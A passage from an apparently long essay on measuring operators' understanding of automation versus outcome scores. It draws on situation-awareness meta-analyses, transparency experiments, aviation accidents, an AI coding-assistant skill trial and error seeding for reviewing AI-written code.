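The experiments show that prediction scores can't replace a test of decisions, but because they compared types of explanation, they don show whether the individuals who predict best also decide best. Having to test decisions separately is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure only understanding, but not for one who already has outcome scores and wants to explain them. Premise 3 is weakest in the second case, because a dozen well-chosen questions after the session take a few minutes and don't interfere with the task.

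### Measuring without asking

If the work can't stop for questions, an expert observer can rate the operator's awareness from her behaviour. Hospitals often use such ratings. Several of the scales also cover teamwork and communication, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* points out that raters often agree less about awareness than about these other skills, probably because they can't observe it directly. An operator who silently clicks on Plan A would give them almost nothing to rate.

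Green and colleagues suggest measuring soldiers' understanding from the reports they already make. Before a mission, commanders list the facts they most need to know about the enemy and the terrain. A tester who knows where the targets are can check how accurate, complete and prompt the soldiers' reports are, without adding separate probes. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method. It also covers only what commanders would ask for anyway, which may not include what an automated system is doing.

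Eye trackers record where people look without interrupting them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed experiments that compared such measures with direct tests. Four of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. This is not strong evidence, since a study can calculate many such measures. Looking is also at most a sign of perception. An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at the bar chart, but not that she realised the rain symbol should have been there.

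Brain measures might reveal more. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 29 people who either performed a set of cockpit-like tasks or only monitored automation. An index of engagement calculated from the EEG predicted their SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty and performance, which is the sort of evidence that incremental validity requires. Blood oxygen in the brain, measured with light, showed no relationship with SAGAT scores in 24 people.

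SAGAT scores during monitoring were about half as high as during active work, and EEG data distinguished the two conditions with 76 percent accuracy. How good that accuracy is depends on how much data came from each condition. Active work had three levels of difficulty and monitoring had only one condition, so if all four contributed equal amounts of data, always answering "active" would be right 75 percent of the time.

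An engagement index might eventually warn a supervisor that an operator has stopped following the automation. It can't replace asking the operator about a particular fact, because a pilot can be fully engaged and still be wrong about which mode the autopilot is in.

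## Whether understanding and outcomes move together

According to premise 2 of the outcome-only argument, any understanding that affects what operators do will show in their outcomes. If so, operators who understand more should usually perform better, and a display that improves understanding should usually improve decisions. Researchers have often correlated awareness scores with performance, and have less often changed a display or tool and measured the effect on both.

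### How well awareness predicts performance

In Endsley's meta-analysis comparing SAGAT with SPAM, performance correlated on average at .46 with SAGAT, in which participants answer questions while the task is frozen, and at .41 with SPAM, in which they answer while it runs. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise together along a straight line. Psychologists usually call .3 medium and .5 large.

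Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that these averages are too high. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. Most of the papers reported several correlations, one for each combination of an awareness score and a performance score, so the average could include a paper's strongest correlation and leave out the rest. When Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the mean fell to .29, and 92 percent of the correlations were below .46.

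The filter makes such a difference because the samples were small, typically 24 people. In a study of that size, a correlation has to be at least .27 to come close to significance, so nothing lower could enter the average. Even if awareness and performance were unrelated, a paper with three independent correlations would have a 27 percent chance that at least one would pass.

Endsley justified the filter by pointing out, correctly, that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". Nobody would expect knowledge of a vehicle's fuel level to predict how fast an operator spots a target. But researchers have to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results. If they use statistical significance to decide, they will dismiss as irrelevant any result that contradicts the theory.

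The same problem affects the finding that 94 percent of SAGAT studies detected an expected difference. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley again gave a study full credit if at least one result was significant, so false positives from analysing many questions separately could have raised that figure.

Even .29 may be too high, because in 14 of the 38 papers the researchers examined another 139 relationships but either left out the results or reported only that they were not significant. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) later searched the literature systematically and found 678 correlations in 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The mean was .26, and none of the ten measures averaged much above a medium correlation. The correlations varied widely, and a single one could plausibly lie anywhere from −.15 to .60.

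A mean of .26 broadly fits the moderate link between situation awareness and performance in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*. Only some of the 265 effect sizes in that meta-analysis concern performance; the others link awareness to seven possible influences on awareness. Endsley and Sasangohar were therefore right that measures of situation awareness predict performance, though not very well.

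### What a correlation of .26 means

A correlation of .26 means awareness accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance (.26 squared). If both scores follow normal curves, an operator in the top half for awareness has a 58 percent chance of also being in the top half for performance.

A researcher who has tested only awareness therefore can't assume that the display with higher awareness scores will lead to better decisions. Bakdash and colleagues drew this conclusion and suggested revising the main theories of situation awareness. The same result also means that a researcher who has scored only decisions can't assume that the operators who decided well understood the situation.

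Part of the weakness is noise, because unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The usual correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If we assume a reliability of .6 for the awareness test and .8 for the performance score, the correlation corrected for measurement error is .26 / √.48, or about .38. Awareness would then still account for only 14 percent of the variation in performance.

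Measurement noise is probably not the only reason awareness and performance scores differ. If both scores measured the same thing, their reliabilities would have to multiply to about .07. Even if the awareness test were only as reliable as the worst result for nursing students (.373), the performance score would need a reliability of .18, so 82 percent of its variation would be noise. A score from one planted event might be that unreliable, but it would be surprising if most were. Correcting for noise is also of little practical use to a tester, who has to work with the noisy scores.

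A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance. If more awareness helps only up to a point, a study of experienced teams might find almost no correlation, even though a team that lost its awareness would do badly.

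None of this refutes premise 2, which concerns only understanding that affects action. A supporter can say that performance also depends on skill, effort and luck, and that many probes ask about things that made no difference to the task. To refute the premise, a researcher would have to show that probes predict how operators will do later, beyond what their results so far already predict. This is incremental validity, and the gain can be calculated from three correlations:

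gain = (u − p × s)² / (1 − s²)

Here u is the correlation between the probe score and later performance, p is the correlation between earlier and later performance, and s is the correlation between the probe score and earlier performance. The gain is the extra share of the variation in later performance that the probes explain.

Suppose u and s are both .26. If earlier performance predicts later performance well, with p at .5, it alone explains 25 percent of the variation, and the probes add only 1.8 points. If the earlier test contained too few errors to predict much, p might be .1. Earlier performance then explains 1 percent, and the probes add 5.9 points. A weak test of understanding therefore adds much more when outcome scores are poor predictors. These figures may overstate what the probes add, since researchers often take both scores in the same session, and a correlation with later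 performance could be lower than .26.

### Air traffic controllers

Few studies have tested incremental validity. In an early one, *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested whether awareness measures improve the prediction of performance once workload is known. Twelve air traffic control instructors, with an average of almost 19 years in the job, each controlled simulated traffic in five half-hour scenarios.

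An expert rated most of these sessions and, at the end of each, counted the control actions still needed to get every aircraft out of the sector. A low count is a sign of efficient control. The controllers rated their workload after every scenario. In three scenarios they also took SAGAT, SPAM or a short version of SART, the self-rating of awareness. In the other two, the experimenters planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, and recorded how many the controllers caught.

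The table shows how much of the variation in each performance score the best equation explained, and what went into it.

| Awareness measure | Expert's rating | Actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | 14%: questions about the future | 74%: effort, questions about the future and the present |
| SPAM | 53%: mental demand, questions about the present | 13%: time to answer questions about the future |
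| SART | 35%: mental demand, supply of attention | 27%: demand, understanding |
| Planted errors (working alone) | 69%: time pressure, errors caught | 29%: self-rated performance only |

In seven of the eight equations, the awareness measure contributed something that workload did not, but the sign of the contribution varied. Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions remaining, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more. The four who were good only at questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and the two who were good only at questions about the future averaged 8. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on current traffic neglect what is coming.

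This would help explain why the correlations in the meta-analyses vary so much and are sometimes negative. If answers about the present and the future have opposite effects, a score that combines them may not predict anything. A test with only questions about the present could even rank the less efficient controllers higher.

The percentages are probably too high. Each controller answered only six two-option questions per method. The researchers also added a measure to an equation if it had less than a 15 percent chance of looking that useful by luck. SPAM alone produced five scores, and if all five were useless and unrelated to each other, there would be a 56 percent chance of at least one being added. The direction of the relationship wasn't stable for workload either, since low mental demand went with better ratings in one equation and worse ratings in another.

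The study gives stronger evidence against treating outcomes as a single, reliable standard. The expert's ratings and the count of remaining actions hardly agreed, with correlations from −.47 to .14 depending on the scenario. By comparison, the correlation of .26 between awareness and performance looks less disappointing. The planted errors, which come closest to the testable responses that Pritchett and colleagues recommended, also gave inconsistent results. Controllers caught about half of them, but those who caught more when working alone did not catch more when working with an assistant (the correlation was −.18). With four errors per scenario, this may be mostly chance, but a tester still could not have relied on one such scenario to identify the careful controllers.

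Durso and colleagues tested whether measures of awareness improve predictions based on workload, which is an easier test than improving predictions based on earlier outcomes. They also tried to predict how many errors controllers had caught in the other scenarios. None of the awareness measures predicted this for controllers working alone. For those with an assistant, SAGAT questions about the present explained 20 percent of the variation, but this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

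### Better choices, slightly worse checking

Experiments that change the automation can show whether understanding and outcomes respond in the same way. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment with the vehicle task, recommendations improved the students' choices but slightly worsened their judgements of the system's information. The 142 students each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. A third saw none of the system's calculations, a third saw bar charts of its final figures, and a third saw both the charts and how the system had arrived at the figures. Only the students with charts used the "Accurate" and "Inaccurate" buttons. About a third of the missions contained an error, so a student who always pressed "Accurate" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

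| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vehicle (142 students) | 85% | 89% |
| Correct judgement of the information (96 students) | 94% | 93% |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 17.4 s | 16.1 s |

Over a block of 60 missions, participants given the recommendations chose the correct vehicle two or three more times and made less than one more wrong judgement. The improvement in choices is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The decline in judgement accuracy only just reached significance (p = .04) and needs replication before anyone relies on it. Results with this task vary. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiment with 73 students, higher transparency didn't improve decision accuracy, although it did in their pooled analysis.

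Gegoff and colleagues also compared the two kinds of chart. Students who could see how the system had reached its figures decided about four seconds faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more, but they were no better at judging whether its information was accurate. If the researchers had measured understanding by trust, they would have reported an improvement that the students' judgements don't support.

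Gegoff and colleagues think the small decline came from less thorough checking rather than a loss of understanding. This is plausible, because students who judge 94 percent of missions correctly know how to find an error and are unlikely to forget how when a recommendation appears. Without advice, they have to work through the figures to choose a vehicle and may notice errors on the way, but a recommendation sometimes lets them skip this work.

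Effort and understanding are hard to separate here because a student has to check the system to find out what it has done on a particular mission. If she doesn't check, she keeps her mental model but loses situation awareness, so the judgement does measure one kind of understanding. The reason she lost awareness still matters when choosing a remedy, since training won't help someone who already knows what to look for.

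An experimenter could pay some students for correct judgements. If the difference between the two conditions then disappeared, effort would be the better explanation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking the students' eye movements, or covering the information so that students have to uncover what they want to read.

The students also learned after every mission whether the information had been accurate and whether they had judged it correctly. This probably kept them alert. Operators rarely get this feedback, so the decline could be larger in real work.

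The outcome scores lead to the right decision about whether to add recommendations to this system, because a four-point gain in accuracy outweighs a one-point drop in checking, at least while the advice stays as good as it was. The judgement scores would become important if the system later made more mistakes.

### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a full power plant. In the first two, the automation worked on individual components and included controllers and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met. The transparent displays had information next to each component about what the automation was doing, and in the second experiment some crews also heard spoken reports of what had failed and why. In the third, the automation carried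 out whole procedures, including a cold start of the plant, and separate displays showed its past and current activities.

Van de Merwe and colleagues set out the results of these and other experiments in their review. The five studies that measured awareness, workload and performance together include the nuclear one, so they provide seven comparisons between more and less transparent automation:

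| Task | Awareness with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Checking plans for a helicopter and drones | Higher on SAGAT, no difference on SART | Faster checks |
| Supervising several drones | Higher | Faster reactions, more items found |
| Nuclear plant, experiment 1 | No difference on SART | Faster reactions, more problems detected, more goals achieved |
| Nuclear plant, experiment 2 | Higher on SART | As in experiment 1 |
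| Nuclear plant, experiment 3 | No difference on the Process Overview Measure | Fewer problems detected, less checking, no difference in goals achieved |
| Keeping a robot on its track | No difference | No difference |
| Monitoring a squad's robot | No difference | No difference |

In five of the seven cases, awareness and performance either both improved or both stayed the same. The exceptions are nuclear experiments 1 and 3, where performance changed and awareness didn't. One score never improved while the other got worse. This is better agreement than one might expect from a correlation of .26, but a display can raise the averages of both scores even if the people with the best awareness aren't the best performers. The table is therefore more useful for choosing a display, while the correlations are more useful for judging an individual.

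A result of "no difference" also means only that the researchers didn't detect one. The 17 studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and the smaller studies could easily have missed a real effect. In nuclear experiment 1, SART may have been the wrong measure because it records how aware operators feel.

Experiment 3 is a good argument for measuring more than one outcome. Measures of awareness and goal achievement alone would have suggested that the new displays made no difference, but crews using them were worse at detecting problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't keep up with both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, separate questions about the two might have shown that the crews knew more about the automation and less about the plant, a difference that a combined score would hide.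 The controllers similarly seemed to know more about the present and less about the future.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from differences in their displays. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, looked at tests of Chen and colleagues' three-level model and found that designers had interpreted the levels differently, sometimes within one display. "Level 2 information" can therefore mean different things in two experiments. Performance only sometimes improved as the model predicts, and three of the experiments reported no results for situation awareness.

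When participants only monitor, awareness and performance can become indistinguishable. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students follow a simulated robot on one of three displays. The students had no decisions to make, so their answers to awareness probes served as a performance measure. Those answers did not differ significantly between displays. An experiment like this can't show whether understanding improves outcomes, because the same answers measure both.

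### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

An older set of experiments shows a more specific way that understanding and decisions can diverge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

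In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict before estimating the price themselves. Those who saw the formula with two features guessed best, but they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula and were told that the model used eight features. The model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

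The experimenters showed participants an unusual apartment last, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the lack of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. Participants who could see the model's formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, found the same result.

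A person who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 can predict the model's price, but to catch its mistake they also have to notice that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked this. In another experiment, they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who estimated all the prices before encountering the model also corrected its errors better, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

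These experiments don't show that understanding makes people worse at catching errors, because the disadvantage was an average for both formulas, and the people who saw the long one were the worst at predicting the model. But the experiments show that a test can measure the wrong kind of understanding. Asking for the model's prediction tests knowledge of the automation, whereas people had missed a fact about the apartment. "Is anything unusual about this apartment?" would have been a better question, and it would also have pointed to the remedy, which the outcome scores alone could not do.

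### Finishing a task without learning from it

The largest difference between understanding and outcomes comes from a trial with programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed coding tasks with a library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz on the library without AI.

According to a summary of the trial by Anthropic, the AI company, developers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not significant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work). The Decoder, a news site, reported that developers with AI ran into fewer errors of every type while coding, so they did at least as well as the others on both time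 and errors.

Shen and Tamkin found a sizeable difference of 0.74 standard deviations on the quiz, but the estimate is imprecise because the trial was small. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be modest or very large. How people used the assistant also seems to matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill formation, points out that those who delegated the work to the assistant had the lowest scores. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the developers chose how much to delegate.

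Encountering more errors may explain why the developers without AI understood the library better. They had to work out why their code failed, and so learned how the library behaves. The developers with AI had fewer errors, which counts as a better outcome during the task, but this also gave them less practice at the debugging they were later tested on. The better outcome may have been one cause of their poorer understanding, which would challenge premise 2 more strongly than a weak correlation would.

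There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to operators. The quiz tested knowledge of the work (the library) rather than of the automation (the AI assistant). And the trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, whereas a researcher choosing between two displays gives everyone automation. The knowledge the quiz tested is still relevant to supervision, because a developer who can't tell why code fails will find it hard to check code that an AI has written.

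A supporter of the outcome-only argument could call the quiz another outcome, because a representative test for developers who have to check an AI's code should include checking. This is a fair reply for the debugging questions, but it means the test of understanding is no longer redundant. The same is true if an operator's answers to an inquiry are counted as outcomes.

An experiment could avoid this dispute about words. A few weeks later, both groups would review AI-written code with planted bugs. The researchers would then check whether the quiz scores predict who finds the bugs, after controlling for how well each developer did on the original coding task.

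## Rare failures and outcomes that cannot be scored

An experiment like this works only if there are enough bugs to find. Many real systems fail so rarely that an operator may see only a few errors in a year. Others do work that nobody can mark as right or wrong until long after the operator has approved it.

### An aid that is right 99 percent of the time

Suppose engineers improve the Recommender until it is right on 99 percent of missions. One operator, Carl, accepts every recommendation. Another, Dana, catches 80 percent of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 1 percent of the right ones.

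| | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 98.2% |
| Errors let through in 10,000 missions | 100 | 20 |
| Good advice rejected in 10,000 missions | 0 | 99 |
| Expected cost per mission | 1.0 | 0.21 |

Carl scores higher than Dana on accuracy, although he will never catch an error. The last row shows the costs if following wrong advice loses a vehicle, and a vehicle costs 100 times as much as the fuel wasted by rejecting good advice. Carl's decisions then cost nearly five times as much as Dana's. Dana does better whenever a missed error costs more than about 1.24 times as much as a wrong rejection.

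Weighting each error by its severity could make outcomes a sufficient measure, but only with a long enough record. In 500 missions, the Recommender makes only about five errors. If Dana catches four of five, the 95 percent confidence interval for her correct rejection rate runs from about 28 to 99 percent. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points either way, a tester would need about 62 errors, or 6,200 missions.

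Weighting also makes luck matter more, because one lost vehicle can outweigh everything else in the record. Over 500 missions, Dana has a 26 percent chance of losing two or more vehicles, and Carl has a 12 percent chance of losing two or fewer.

### When the operator has to take over

Sometimes the automation stops and the operator has to do the task herself. After watching a machine work, she may have lost track of the situation or be out of practice. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task using an expert system, which then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had while the system worked strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

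The problem may get worse as the automation does more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, which fall harder the taller they are. Three of these four researchers had looked for this "lumberjack effect" in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A program with a low degree of automation might only gather and analyse information, while one with a high degree might also choose an action or carry it out.

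Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 |
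| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids and found one of the clearest trade-offs between routine performance and performance after a breakdown. The degree of automation correlated at .91 with routine performance, −.82 with performance after a breakdown and −.71 with situation awareness. A designer who tested only working automation would therefore tend to choose the system that left operators worst prepared for a breakdown.

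The meta-analysis doesn't show that a test of awareness would have warned the designer. Besides using tests such as SAGAT, it counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. These errors are outcomes, so they can't show what a test of understanding would add. The results of the 11 experiments also differed. Five found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more awareness.

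### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with airline pilots, found that more automation improved routine performance, and none of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that complex systems such as nuclear plants differ in kind from tasks that students can learn in a few hours. However, two of the four experiments were very small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, so they could easily have missed a trade-off.

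In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the effect among licensed crews in a simulator of a full nuclear plant. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In every scenario, a relief valve stuck open. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault.

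Wickens and colleagues did not accept this as a proper test. The valve had failed but the procedure system had not, and an aid that still works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The awareness questions tested whether operators knew which plant measurements were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. In their own ratings, though, crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

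Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The trade-off is fairly well supported for students but still an open question for expert crews. In the nuclear experiment, the crews' performance didn't change, their awareness scores rose and their own ratings got worse. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have concluded that the automation was harmless, helpful or harmful, depending on which one they chose.

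### Safe landings before a crash

In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet while the aircraft was almost 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from that altimeter and reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the approach path while the aircraft slowed.

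The captain had flown 737s for more than 10,000 hours, but the pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The flight recorder covered eight flights, and the same problem had occurred on two earlier approaches. Both ended in safe landings, so an outcome measure would have scored them as successes.

Investigators had to infer what that crew believed, because all the pilots died. They could ask the pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. The pilot at the controls had almost 10,000 hours of experience, but very few on the 777. He believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, but he had unintentionally put it in a mode that did not control speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he had misunderstood the system, and also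 blamed its complexity and the way Boeing's manuals described it.

In both cases the autothrottle worked as programmed. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the cockpit display should help crews understand what the automation is doing even when it works as designed.

A tester could have discovered either misunderstanding on the ground. She can ask which altimeter the autothrottle uses without having to imagine a faulty one, and check the answer against the design documents. She can work through a list of which systems depend on which sensors, whereas nobody can list all the ways they might fail together. But it is easy to pick the right question after the accident, and an exam on every such connection in a 737 would be very long.

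Studying only accidents also can't show how often operators misunderstand automation, or how much those misunderstandings add to the risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls users' misunderstanding of a system "a significant contributor to incidents of harm". But investigators look for misunderstandings after a crash, and nobody questions most crews who land safely. If half of the crews who land safely also misunderstand the autothrottle, finding the same misunderstanding in half of all accidents would not show that it makes accidents more likely. Airlines could find out how common such misunderstandings are by asking crews the same questions after ordinary flights.

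### Planting a rare failure

Measuring only outcomes doesn't require waiting for a crash, because testers can plant failures in a simulator. A simulator could have reproduced the faulty altimeter safely, and a crew's response would have been better evidence than its answers in a classroom. But it is hard to make a planted failure as unexpected as it would be in service.

Pharmer and colleagues told their students that Caskade, the collision-avoidance aid, was reliable but not perfect. For the first experiment, they chose an error rate of one turn in eight "somewhat arbitrarily", so that students would neither ignore the aid nor rely on it too much. This rate produces useful data, but a student who expects errors differs from a navigator whose aid has been right all year. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) note that researchers rarely study automation that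 almost never fails, although people will rely on it in high-stakes work.

People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones. In one experiment, pilots diagnosed failures more accurately when 75 percent of the trials contained one than when 25 percent did. In a half-hour flight simulation with a single failure, more people detected it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

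Greater reliability doesn't always make people less watchful, however. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all three, perhaps because they trusted the system as a whole and divided their attention evenly. They missed about 2.5 times as many failures when the automation overlooked a problem as when it raised a false alarm. But everyone had a display that failed often, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people behave when they have seen no failures.

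A researcher who wants to study first failures gets only one observation from each person. If 50 percent of operators would catch the failure with one display and 70 percent with another, the researcher needs about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It is possible to recruit that many students, but hardly that many members of licensed nuclear crews.

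Testers also have to think of the failure in advance. In a set of 164 studies of driving automation, only two used the broad kind of failure that occurred at Amsterdam, where a fault elsewhere misled automation that was otherwise working. Many experimenters also make the automation fail at random, so participants can't benefit from knowing when it tends to fail. In real work, failures often depend on conditions that experienced operators learn to recognise, such as the weather. Experiments with random failures may therefore underestimate the value of understanding.

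Some failures are gradual or too small to notice at once. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation that became less reliable. It estimates how far reliability had to drop before people had a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure within a given time. Researchers could use this threshold to compare displays, but to calculate it they must know the automation's actual reliability. In ordinary use, that means knowing which of its answers were right.

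### Work that nobody can mark in time

The National Academies committee describes operations in which AI acts so fast, or on so much data, that nobody can expect people to step in before an error. Operators may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. These decisions are hard to score because they are rare and nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently.

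A similar problem arises when people review AI work that is beyond their own ability. Suppose an AI system writes a program that calculates drug doses for a hospital, and a programmer who could not have written it has an afternoon to review it. The hospital knows immediately whether she approved the program, but it may take months to discover a wrong dose and may never discover a small error. If the hospital counts every approved program as a success in the meantime, her outcome score is just her acceptance rate.

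Working with AI may also make an operator a weaker reviewer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI often automates a decision it was meant to support. The person making the decision may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Their argument is conceptual, but it is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's 2026 finding that developers with an AI assistant learned less about the library they were using.

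The hospital can still plant bugs in the program, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose testers add ten bugs, and the programmer finds seven of them along with 14 that the AI made. If both kinds are equally easy to find, she has found about 70 percent of the AI's bugs, so the AI made about 20 and about six remain.

But the testers can add only the kinds of bug they think of. An AI system that writes better code than they do may make fewer obvious mistakes, and its mistakes may be harder to find. If the programmer is only half as likely to find the AI's bugs as the planted ones, the 14 she found are 35 percent of the AI's 40 bugs, and 26 remain. Her score on the planted bugs would be the same if she were equally likely to find both kinds.

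Another way is to have people review easier work that experts can mark, and assume they would do as well on harder work. This assumption becomes riskier as the gap in difficulty grows. The problem is much smaller when a computer can check the result, as it can for some mathematical proofs. The reviewer then mainly has to check that the statement proved is the one people wanted.

### Questions that still have an answer key

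A test of understanding needs questions with known answers. If nobody knows whether the program's doses are right, testers can't score a reviewer's judgment of them, but they can still ask what the program does. For example, they can ask whether it uses the patient's current weight or the weight at admission, and what happens if a kidney test result is missing. Testers can find the answers by running the program.

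Questions about the AI system that wrote the program are harder, but some can also have an answer key. If the reviewer predicts that the AI would have handled missing results differently under other instructions, testers can give it those instructions several times and check whether it does. Testers should be more careful with the AI's explanation of why it chose a method, because it may not match how the AI produced the code.

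A reviewer could answer all these questions correctly and still approve a dangerous program. She may know that it uses the weight at admission without knowing that this is unsafe for some patients, just as people who could predict an apartment model's prices still missed its mistakes. A wrong answer is more informative, because if she doesn't know what the program does when a kidney result is missing, she can't have checked that it does the right thing. Her approval is then no evidence that this part of the program is safe, even if no patient is ever harmed.

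Questions can also make up for a shortage of errors. Suppose half of an aid's operators know when it tends to fail. They catch 80 percent of its errors, and the other operators catch 20 percent. If a tester sees an operator catch one error, the probability that the operator knows when the aid tends to fail rises from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of those who know and 30 percent of the others can answer a certain question about the aid. One correct answer alone raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent, almost as much as catching an error. If the aid is right on 99 percent of missions, the tester would wait 100 missions on average for an error, but she can ask the question at any time.

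These figures are invented. A real tester would have to establish them by giving the question to many operators and counting how many errors each group catches, which requires a task with known answers and plenty of failures. A simulator can provide both for an aid that rarely fails. For work that nobody can score, she has to use figures from easier work and hope that the same knowledge still matters.

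## Choosing measures for research, approval and daily use

Whether questions like these are worth asking depends on what someone will do with the answers. A designer may only need to choose between two displays, while a researcher wants to know why one works better. A regulator has to decide whether a control room is safe enough to use. Once a system is in use, its owner has to notice when operators stop catching its mistakes.

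### What another measure is worth

Researchers often choose measures out of habit, or collect as many as they can. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, criticised both practices in 2008 and proposed five criteria instead:

- Experimental constraints: how much time and money the measure takes, and whether it works in the planned setting.
- Comprehensive understanding: how much it reveals beyond the measures already collected, and whether it helps explain their results.
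- Construct validity: whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.
- Statistical efficiency: whether the study will produce enough observations, and large enough differences, to analyse.
- Measurement technique efficiency: whether collecting it disturbs the participants or the task.

The second criterion is close to incremental validity. Donmez and colleagues point out that when a study has one measure of mission success, researchers usually learn more from adding a measure of the operator than from adding a second measure of success. If two measures correlate highly, collecting both may be a waste. Tests of awareness overlap little with performance measures, correlating with them at only about .26. But random numbers would also correlate weakly with performance, so a new measure also has to predict or explain something.

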